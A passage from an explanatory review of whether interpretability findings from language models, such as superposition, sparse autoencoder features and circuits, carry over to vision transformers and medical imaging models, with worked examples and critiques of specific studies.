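# Do interpretability findings from language models replicate in vision and medical models?

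## Four claims about language models and what would count as replicating them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each stage for a given input. They then try to establish which properties of the input the activations carry and which of those properties the output depends on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers developed most current methods on language models, the networks behind chatbots.

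Interpretability research on language models has produced four claims: a model stores a concept as a direction in its activations, it stores more concepts than it has neurons, a tool called a sparse autoencoder can recover those concepts, and a small part of the network, called a circuit, is enough to produce a given behaviour. Networks with similar architectures now classify photographs and analyse X-rays, tissue slides and heart traces. Experiments can test whether the four claims hold for these networks too, but the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a replication.

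### Transformers for text and for images

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer for text works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms what is there. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that after L layers the vector at a given position is

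h_L = h₀ + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output)

where h₀ is the vector that entered the first layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its additive form is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of analysis: one can ask what a single component contributed, and take that contribution out.

A vision transformer (ViT) applies the same architecture to images. It cuts an image into square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce one vector per patch, called a patch token. Most ViTs add a class token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes the class token's role as absorbing global context through attention. Some ViTs also add a few more spare vectors, called registers. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel,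 Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that turns an image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers each: 256 patch tokens, a class token and four registers.

The vision models that recur in this research differ mainly in what they learned from. A supervised ViT learns from human labels, typically the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, and ends in a layer that scores each category. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. Their image and text encoders are trained together to give matching pairs similar vectors, so a user can classify an image by comparing its vector with those of candidate descriptions.

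DINOv2 and DINOv3, both from Meta, learn from images alone, without human labels. One copy of the network, the student, learns to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Siméoni and colleagues (2025) say in *DINOv3* that the method can scale because it needs no manual annotation. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of vision models on ultrasound, Meta trained it on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts and then distilled it into smaller versions, some with fewer than 100 million parameters.

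These are all foundation models, large networks trained once on broad data and then reused by others for many tasks. Medical foundation models are trained the same way on narrower data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) cites one example, BiomedCLIP, which was trained on fifteen million image-text pairs from the scientific literature. Researchers also use general models directly in medicine, as the ultrasound and polyp studies do with the DINO family.

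### What the claims say

The linear representation claim is that a network stores concepts as directions in the space of its activations. If so, projecting an activation onto a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the claim, in which all concepts are stored this way, from a weak version, in which some are.

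Superposition is the claim that a network can store more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. This is possible because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. The overlap causes interference, since reading one concept picks up traces of the others, but the interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated things as a result, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

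Fel and colleagues state the two claims together, under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. An activation vector a satisfies it if

a = zD

where D is a dictionary of c directions, called atoms, and z is a list of c coefficients that records how much of each atom the activation contains. Three conditions apply:

- There are many more atoms than dimensions (c ≫ d).
- The atoms are nearly orthogonal. Each has length 1, and the overlap |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| between any two different atoms is at most some small number ε.
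- Few coefficients are active. At most k of the c entries in z differ from zero, with k much smaller than c.

In their own study of DINOv2, d is 768, c is 32,000 and k is 8. Linear storage and superposition are separate parts of this definition. A network that gave every concept its own neuron would store concepts linearly without superposition, so evidence that a concept has a direction does not show that the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

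If the hypothesis holds, finding a model's concepts becomes a matter of finding D. That is the dictionary learning claim: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations out of a few active units, can recover the atoms without anyone naming the concepts in advance. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard encoder and decoder. In the letters used above they are

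z = σ(aW + b)

â = zD + b′

The encoder matrix W and the function σ turn the activation a into sparse coefficients z, and the decoder adds up the corresponding atoms to give â, an approximation of a. The vectors b and b′ are learned offsets. The common variants differ in how they keep z sparse or how they organise the dictionary:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative coefficients to zero and minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁, so that it pays for reconstruction error and also for the total size of its coefficients.
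- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero, which removes the need for a penalty that also shrinks the useful coefficients.
- A Matryoshka SAE has to rebuild the activation from its first m₁ atoms alone, then from its first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary, which pushes general concepts into the early atoms and leaves specific ones to the later.

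The Matryoshka design addresses a known fault in ordinary SAEs. With a large dictionary, an ordinary SAE tends to replace a general concept such as "punctuation mark" with separate units for commas, full stops and question marks, because it can then use fewer units per input. Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on the language model Gemma-2-2B and got cleaner concepts but slightly worse reconstruction. Within months, *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to MAIRA-2, a radiology language model that takes images as well as text. That study used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active units across a batch but lets individual inputs use more or fewer.

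The circuits claim is about computation. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, treat a transformer as a graph in which attention heads and MLPs are the nodes, and each edge carries one component's output through the residual stream to a later component. A circuit is a subset of the edges. To test one, a researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information, then lets the edges inside the circuit carry their clean values while all other edges carry corrupted ones. Swapping activations between runs in this way is called activation patching. The circuit is faithful if

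M(E) − M(C) ≤ ε

where M measures performance on the task, E is the full set of edges and C is the circuit. Faithfulness on a set of test inputs is a claim of sufficiency. Barez and colleagues point out that a faithful circuit may still miss redundant pathways, or rare cases that the model handles some other way.

### From images to text and back

Research on circuits started in vision models and came to language models later, although the word "replication" suggests the opposite order. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) based its case almost entirely on InceptionV1, an image classifier. It proposed that features, the properties of the input that a network represents, correspond to directions; that weighted connections join features into circuits; and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which it called universality. It also described superposition,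 after Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cars and saw that the next layer spread the car feature over neurons that mostly detected dogs.

Universality is the proposal that matters most for replication, and it had the least evidence. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four image networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. They had also seen low-level features of this kind in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. They described this evidence as "anecdotal" and left open whether most features recur across networks or only a few low-level ones do.

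The programme then moved to text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) extended the idea of universality to attention heads in language models. An induction head is part of a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Researchers later developed tools for tracing circuits edge by edge in language models, and Żukowska and colleagues report that circuit work in vision had meanwhile stayed at the level of neurons, channels and features. Similarly, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) notes that researchers have studied SAEs mostly in language models and have only recently turned to images.

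So researchers are applying the methods to vision again, but to different networks than before. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network with no attention heads or tokens. The 2020 results therefore make it more plausible that image models have features and circuits, but they don't settle anything about ViTs.

One recent result suggests that asking whether circuits are universal may be too broad a question. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code across two languages. Both models had circuits for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths and built up the circuits differently over the layers. Two models are too few to say which difference in their training was responsible. Still, if the pattern is general, finding a circuit at a different layer in a vision model should not count as a failed replication, though finding a circuit for a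 different concept might.

### The claims are not settled for language models either

Barez and colleagues review the evidence for each claim in language models and find every claim contested to some degree. They list counterexamples to linear representation, including features that interact nonlinearly and features spread over several subspaces, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. They say superposition is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are the usual evidence for it, but they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Training an SAE twice on the same data can also produce substantially different dictionaries.

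Circuit explanations have been revised too, even for small networks. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of simple algebraic tasks. One team explained the learned algorithm in 2023, and another argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both explanations were partial and gave a broader one.

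When a language-model finding fails to appear in an image model, vision may differ from language, or the original finding may have been weaker than it looked.

### Why transfer is uncertain

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a researcher can corrupt a sentence by swapping one name for another and leaving every other token unchanged. Images have no equivalent swap, because pixels vary continuously and the evidence for a zebra is spread over many patches. Żukowska and colleagues had to cut out the animal with a segmentation mask and use a second model to fill in a plausible background. Any traces of the editing become part of the comparison.

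A patch also has no entry in a vocabulary. When an SAE unit in a language model responds to a handful of tokens, a researcher can list them, and the list is already in words. A unit in a ViT responds to regions of images, and somebody has to look at them and decide what they have in common, because people haven't already divided patches into concepts as they have with text.

The models also differ in their output. A language model predicts the next token, so every experiment has a ready measure of behaviour. A supervised ViT scores a fixed list of categories, and CLIP scores an image against descriptions the researcher chooses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 output only vectors, so a researcher who wants to study a behaviour must first train a readout on them, and the result describes the network and the readout together. Information also flows differently. In the usual language model, each token can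 draw only on earlier ones, whereas in a ViT every patch can draw on every other from the first layer on.

Medical data pose a further difficulty because they are narrow and many of their properties occur together. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, an SAE that learns only from reconstruction cannot reliably separate them. Imperfect correlation can also cause problems. Bussmann and colleagues describe how an SAE may merge "red" and "triangle" into one "red triangle" unit, since this requires one active unit instead of two. Suppose that nearly every X-ray of a collapsed lung in a training set also shows the tube that doctors insert to treat it. An SAE could then form one unit for the pair, and a radiologist could reasonably label it "collapsed lung". The label would fail on untreated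 patients, for whom it matters most.

### Four levels of replication

A report that an interpretability method "works" on medical scans can mean very different things. It helps to distinguish four levels.

1. The method runs. An SAE rebuilds image activations from a few active units, or a search returns a small circuit. This shows that the procedure copes with the new data. It does not show that the units mean anything, and Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without capturing the computation that produced them.
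2. The same finding appears under a comparable test. If SAE units in language models are easier to interpret than neurons, then units in a ViT should beat that ViT's neurons on a similar measure.
3. The finding survives a control that could expose an artefact. A researcher might repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, or train the SAE again from a different starting point. If the random network yields equally convincing concepts, the method is producing them.
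4. An intervention changes the output as predicted. The researcher removes, adds or swaps the supposed concept or circuit, having said beforehand what should happen.

Interventions matter because information can sit in a network unused. Zhao makes the point about probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off the activations: a probe can succeed on a concept that plays no part in the model's answer. Activation patching tests for use, and Zhao gives a normalised score for it:

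ρ = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The terms use the same measure of behaviour, such as the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers, on three runs: the corrupted run with clean activations patched in, the corrupted run without the patch, and the clean run. A score near 1 means the patched activations restore most of the behaviour, and a score near 0 means they restore almost none. Neither score is conclusive, because other parts of the network may carry the same information, and a patch can put the model into a state that no real input would produce.

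Studies do not always reach the levels in order. A team can edit a direction in a medical model and see the diagnosis change without checking whether a random direction of the same length would have changed it as much. Zhao recommends control interventions on unrelated activations for this reason, and a study that omits them has reached the fourth level but skipped the third.

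## Superposition: toy models and the study of single neurons

The main theoretical argument for superposition comes from a network small enough to analyse completely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained this network on synthetic data with known features, so they could check whether it stored more features than it had dimensions. Nobody has a list of the features for a trained vision model, and most disagreements about superposition in real networks stem from not knowing what the features are.

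### The toy model

The input is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature. In a vision model, x₁ might record a curve and x₂ a floppy ear. The network compresses x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Training adjusts W and the offsets b to reduce the loss

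L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a weight that Elhage and colleagues set by hand. They also set how rare the features are: each is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Writing out the network's estimate of a single feature shows why rarity matters:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If no other feature is active, the sum is zero, however much the directions overlap. The ReLU removes negative interference. A negative bᵢ removes small positive interference, but also shrinks the true values a little.

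Elhage and colleagues trained this network with 20 features and 5 dimensions. Without the ReLU, it stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were common. As they made the features rarer, the network began to store more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. It first placed these in pairs pointing in opposite directions, then in more complicated arrangements as the features became rarer still. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same.

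An opposite pair stores two features in one dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. When only f₁ is active, ReLU(h) returns it exactly, and when only f₂ is active, ReLU(−h) does. The code fails only when both are active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all of the variance of both features as they become rarer, while no linear decoder can recover more than half.

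### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has five equally important features in two dimensions, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Each direction has length 1 and is 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two, so it overlaps with its neighbours by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and with the others by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Suppose also that each feature is either 0 or 1, and that every offset is −0.31, which is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

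If one feature is active, its estimate is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The estimates for its two neighbours are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the remaining two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Only the active feature has a nonzero estimate, but that estimate is too low. Longer directions would correct some of the error.

If two neighbouring features are active, the network correctly outputs 1.00 for both. If the two are not neighbours, they point in nearly opposite directions and largely cancel, and their sum points exactly at the feature between them. The network then outputs 0.31 for that absent feature and 0 for both features that are present. Half of the ten possible pairs fail this way. If all five features are active, their directions add up to zero, so h is zero.

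So the pentagon is a good arrangement only if features are rarely active together. If the features are independent and each is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 2% of inputs. If each is active 50% of the time, this happens in about 81% of inputs. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and guess the average value of each of the other three. The table compares the expected squared error of the two arrangements, summed over the five features.

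| Each feature is active in | Two or more coincide in | Error, pentagon | Error, two stored and three dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of inputs | 2% of inputs | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 50% of inputs | 81% of inputs | 1.47 | 0.75 |

When each feature is active 5% of the time, the pentagon has less than a third of the error of the alternative. The errors are equal at about 27%, and at 50% the pentagon's error is about twice as large.

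### What the theory predicts for images and medical data

Superposition concerns the features stored in one vector, and a vision transformer spreads an image over hundreds of vectors. A whole street photograph looks like the 50% row of the table, because it contains edges, colours, textures, windows, cars and shadows all at once, but few features should be active together in a single patch token. More may be active in the class token, unless training has led the network to discard most of them.

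The vector must also be wider when more features are active together. Shi and colleagues report that for a single linear map to recover any combination of active features, the vector's width must grow nearly with the square of the number active. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of the vector need a width that grows roughly in proportion to that number, but a network layer cannot easily run such a search.

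The theory therefore predicts that image models will use both dedicated and shared directions. Brightness and edge orientation matter in a large fraction of patches, so they should get their own directions, while rare features such as dog breeds and musical instruments should share directions. Finding superposition among rare object features would be consistent with finding separate edge detectors in the same network.

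It is unclear whether the toy models predict superposition for narrow medical data. Every frontal chest X-ray shows ribs and a heart, and a feature that is always present can go into the offset b and needs no direction. Most diseases are rare, which favours superposition. But a narrow dataset may have fewer properties worth storing than the network has dimensions, and then overlapping them has no benefit.

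The calculation above assumed independence, but medical data contain correlations. Two independent findings that each occur in 5% of scans coincide in 0.25% of them. If they always occur together, they coincide in 5%, twenty times as often, and an overlap between their directions would cause twenty times as much error. The network would do better to keep them at right angles, or to merge them if nothing in its training requires it to tell them apart. Findings that never occur together, such as a mild and a severe grade of the same disease, can share a dimension as an opposite pair without causing this error. Working out the amount of superposition in a medical model therefore requires knowing how many features it stores, how often each is active, and which ones coincide, not just that its data are medical.

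### Why a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence

In practice, researchers rarely know any of these numbers, and they have usually pointed to polysemantic neurons instead. A small example shows how such neurons can arise without a single extra feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features, cat faces (f₁) and car fronts (f₂), as follows:

neuron 1 = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

neuron 2 = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

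The network has only rotated its two features away from its neurons. Neuron 1 responds to both cats and cars, so anyone who looked at the images that activate it most would call it polysemantic, but the two features are orthogonal and there are as many dimensions as features. Adding the two neurons' activations and dividing by √2 recovers f₁ exactly, whether or not a car is present.

Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition without mentioning neurons. Their definition requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder of a stated type can recover each feature to a stated accuracy. They measure the degree of superposition by the number of recoverable features per dimension, which a list of polysemantic neurons does not provide.

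Rotation is more plausible in some parts of a network than in others. Elhage and colleagues distinguish layers with a privileged basis from layers without one. Inside an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to align with single neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on each coordinate. In the simplest case, one could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing the network's output. Single coordinates of the residual stream would then be uninterpretable even without superposition, so finding them uninterpretable is not evidence of superposition.

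### Neurons in trained image networks

InceptionV1 contains the best-known examples of both easily interpreted and hard-to-interpret neurons. Many of its early neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Deeper in the network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer.

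In *The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and recovered curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covered. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. This shows that a method popular with language models can find features in a convolutional image network that are missed by studying neurons one by one.

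It is less clear that the missing detectors were in superposition. The angle of a curve varies continuously, so a curve halfway between the preferred angles of two neurons would activate both moderately, and an autoencoder with spare units could assign that joint pattern its own unit. The new unit would correctly describe what the layer represents, but two neurons that divide a range of angles between them are not storing an unrelated extra feature. To settle this, one would have to show that several curves at different angles can be read back separately when they appear together.

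*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found curve detectors in a vision transformer too. It trained autoencoders on every layer of a supervised ViT and measured how strongly each curve unit in the second layer responded as a curve was rotated. Each unit responded most strongly to a specific angle, and together the units covered the full circle, as in InceptionV1. This supports Olah and colleagues' proposal of universality. The architecture still affects the features, though. One unit in the first layer detected L-shaped corners only when the corner fitted inside a single patch.

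The same paper states that ViTs are more polysemantic than convolutional networks, which would matter a good deal here if it were well supported. The passage that makes this claim relies on citations to three works, not on measurements. One is the toy-model paper, which trained no vision transformers, and another is a mathematical analysis of transformers for text.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) is the third. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most, crops each to the relevant part, and uses a model such as CLIP to place the crops in a space where similar content lies close together. From these positions it computes how clear, polysemantic and redundant neurons are. For convolutional networks, Dreyer and colleagues crop by tracing which pixels contributed to the neuron's activation.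 That method was not available for ViTs, so they used enlarged maps of where the neuron was active. If the ViT crops include more background, an equally clear neuron would score lower in a ViT than in a convolutional network. A comparison between architectures would have to use the same cropping method for both.

People who rated neurons and autoencoder units in ViTs without knowing which was which found the autoencoder units easier to interpret. But those autoencoders were trained on the residual stream. If the neurons were coordinates of that stream, a rotation of the features relative to the coordinates would be enough to explain the neurons' low ratings, even without superposition. ViT neurons may well be more polysemantic than those of convolutional networks, but the evidence is weak.

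### Is superposition stronger in biological images?

In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) claim that superposition becomes "extraordinarily prominent" in biology. They grew neurons from stem cells of healthy people and of Parkinson's patients with one of three mutations, then stained the nuclei, mitochondria and lysosomes (which break down cell waste). They trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 images to tell the four groups apart. A linear classifier using the network's 512-dimensional vectors was 90.3% accurate. They then trained sparse autoencoders with up to 8,192 units on one of the network's layers.

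Their general argument is that biological states vastly outnumber the dimensions of any network, and that biological data are sparse, with many zeros. But superposition depends on how many states the network stores, not how many exist in nature, and a network trained to separate four groups has little need to store thousands. The network did learn more than its labels, since its vectors also predicted how many cells had died, but this falls far short of showing that it stored more than 512 features.

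The second part seems to confuse two kinds of sparsity. Tables of gene counts from single cells are full of zeros, but sparsity in the toy model depends on how often a feature of the input is active, and almost every living neuron contains mitochondria and lysosomes. The argument could still partly hold because these structures may be absent from a particular location in the image, but zeros in gene data don't show how often that happens.

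Park and colleagues offer three measurements as evidence that their autoencoders undo superposition. One is the overlap between dictionary atoms, which fell from 0.160 to 0.082 as the dictionary grew from 600 units to 4,096. However, the 600-unit autoencoder is a stand-in for the original network, so the starting figure describes the network only indirectly. They also trained the stand-in with a much weaker sparsity penalty. Among their 4,096-unit autoencoders, a stronger penalty alone lowered the overlap from 0.099 to 0.052. At 8,192 units the overlap rose again, to 0.104. The overlap seems to depend at least as much on how the autoencoder is trained as on the underlying network.

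Another measurement is effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the data are spread. It rose as the dictionary grew, and Park and colleagues take this to show that concepts formerly packed together had been separated. But a larger dictionary can raise the effective rank even if there was nothing to separate. For example, ten units that each respond to a different range of brightness would spread the data over about ten directions, even though they encode only one property.

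The last measurement is visual. Some channels of the original network responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, while autoencoder units picked out single structures such as the nuclear envelope. This is evidence that the channels are polysemantic, but it has the weakness described above. The study also reports that mitochondria and lysosomes cluster together around the nucleus, so a channel that responds to both could represent a single feature, the region around the nucleus.

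Park and colleagues also offer a proof that superposition distorts the distances between a network's vectors. Let d be the number of dimensions, m the number of concepts, W the matrix of their directions and G a table of how similar the concepts really are. They give the bound

‖WᵀW − G‖² ≥ (Tr(G) − d)² / (m − d)

where Tr(G) is the sum of the diagonal of G. The derivation begins from m > d, so it takes superposition as given and works out a consequence. As stated, the bound is also too strong. Consider two concepts that always occur together, so that every entry of G is 1, and store both in the same single dimension. The stored similarities then match G perfectly and the left side is 0, but the right side is (2 − 1)²/(2 − 1) = 1. The bound does hold if the concepts are unrelated to one another, and Park and colleagues stress that biological concepts are not.

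The experiments support a narrower but still useful claim, that the autoencoders gave units more specific to particular mutations than the network's own channels. Classifiers using those units were right 88–90% of the time, close to the original. The study explains this result by superposition, but testing that explanation would require showing that more than 512 features can be read back from the 512 dimensions.

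### The return to neurons

While biologists were adopting superposition as a premise, several language-model researchers began to doubt the observations that had made it popular. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons have one main function. This was partly a retraction, because Cammarata had co-discovered the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over dog neurons. Under the new interpretation, no later neuron reads the supposedly hidden combination, and the circuit shows ordinary generalisation.

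The essay includes the closest thing to a direct test of superposition in an image network. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that the field had since adopted to help deep networks learn. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were interpretable, but 99–100% were in the retrained version. Because the network's size and training data were unchanged, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the original's neurons were uninterpretable because it had too little room for its features. Cammarata blames the original architecture and weak tools for examining neurons.

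Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smallest versions had more general neurons. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds. If small networks pack unrelated features together, the smallest versions should have had the strangest neurons instead.

That pattern is consistent with the toy model's mathematics, which also predicts that a network will drop less important features when sharing neurons between features causes too much interference. A small network that still represents "car" but no longer distinguishes one make of car from another is doing something similar. The experiment counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's neurons, but leaves open whether sharing neurons helps some other image network.

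This result calls for caution because "easily interpretable" is a human judgement and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The result also comes from a convolutional network, not a ViT. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a layer could store further features as weak patterns across many neurons, and inspecting neurons one at a time would not reveal them.

The evidence is broader for language models. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata notes that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and traced circuits directly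 through the neurons.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Tigges and colleagues tested neurons by switching them off in a Qwen model that sends each token through a few specialised blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the others, but that some were polysemantic.

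*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to this work, shows that sparsity can mean using either a small share of a model's neurons or a small number of them. It applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, with the share falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is clear, a person has to read more of them to explain one prediction of a large model.

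In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added the name "John", although its inputs alone would suggest that it mixes computer security with the Bible. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

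This approach could change how researchers interpret polysemantic neurons in image networks, which are considered polysemantic mostly because of the images that activate them. A neuron that responds to cats and cars might have a single effect on later layers. However, the method would need some adapting. Shone and Dunlap could describe a neuron's effect in words because a language model outputs words. In a supervised ViT, one could use the category scores, but these are much coarser, and DINOv2 has no labelled outputs.

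Even if the neurons in a ViT are clean, the ViT may still use superposition in its residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons, partly because the stream has a much greater need for compression. In a standard ViT, each MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and every layer has to communicate through the stream. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata can be right about neurons while autoencoders trained on the residual stream still find more features than it has dimensions. The large dictionary that Fel and colleagues fitted to DINOv2 is relevant to the residual stream, not the neurons, but researchers choose a dictionary's size, so the size alone is not evidence of superposition.

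## Sparse autoencoders trained on general vision models

The units in an SAE's dictionary are more informative than its size, because researchers can examine what the units respond to, how many are needed to represent an image, and whether different models share them. In 2025 several teams trained SAEs on CLIP, DINOv2 and similar models, and each found units that are easy to interpret. It is less clear how common such units are and what they show about the model.

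### Training and reading an SAE on images

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) followed a typical procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*. They ran the 1.2 million ImageNet training images through two 12-layer ViTs, one trained as CLIP and one as DINOv2, and recorded each model's activations at layer 11, the second-to-last.

One study trained SAEs on patch tokens from a CLIP model. The model divides each image into 196 patches, so ImageNet yields about 235 million vectors, and the study trained each SAE on 100 million of them. An SAE trained on patch tokens can show where in an image a unit is active. Other teams train on the class token, which gives one vector per image. This takes less compute and suits questions about whole images, but it doesn't show where a unit is active.

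The ReLU SAE had 24,576 units, 32 for each of the 768 dimensions. Stevens and colleagues chose its sparsity penalty weight and learning rate by inspecting the resulting features. That is sensible for building a useful tool, but the clarity of the units is partly a result of this selection.

To interpret a unit, a researcher computes its coefficient for many patches, looks at the images containing the patches with the highest coefficients, and guesses what those images have in common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes units in a supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP that responded to lines, colours, textures, positions in the image, backgrounds and objects, some as specific as ripple patterns or watermarks.

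### A unit for Brazil

Unit 6,909 of the CLIP dictionary is an example of how researchers label a unit from its activations. The unit is active on pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the tiled pavement of Copacabana beach. These pictures look very different, but the label "Brazil" covers them all, which "city" or "beach" would not. If that label is right, the unit should be inactive on similar pictures from elsewhere. Stevens and colleagues tested it on pictures of Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag, and it was inactive on both.

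They then looked for the same concept in DINOv2. Unit 9,823 of the DINOv2 dictionary was active on the Brazilian pictures, so someone who had seen only those might have labelled it "Brazil" too. But the ImageNet images that activate it most strongly are of lamps. Checking a label therefore requires testing both whether pictures of the concept activate the unit and whether the pictures that activate the unit show the concept.

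Another CLIP unit was active on crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes, while the closest DINOv2 unit missed some of them. Stevens and colleagues conclude that learning from text gave CLIP abstract and cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. The examples fit this conclusion, but they are a few units found by hand, and the two models also learned from different images. Failing to find a unit for a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks it. A DINOv2 SAE with a different penalty, or one trained on more pictures of Brazil than ImageNet contains, might have had a Brazil unit. The team also suppressed units, such as one for blue feathers, and saw the predicted bird species change, which is a stronger test than looking at images.

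### Scoring units by the similarity of their images

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of units by hand. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are to one another. A separate image model, the judge, turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images n and m. The unit's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, is rₙ. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit:

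MS = Σ rₙrₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙrₘ

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but the published scores are so high that they make sense only with the version above.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on class tokens from a large CLIP model, with 20 active units per image, and used DINOv2 to compute the scores. In the last layer, the average score was 0.01 for the original neurons, 0.16 for a Matryoshka SAE with as many units as there were neurons, and 0.23 for one with four times as many. About 90% of the units in the smaller SAE scored higher than the neurons, so the improvement does not require extra units.

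To check the score against human judgement, researchers showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 pairs, people's choices matched the score from 56% of the time when the two units' scores were nearly equal to more than 90% when they were far apart.

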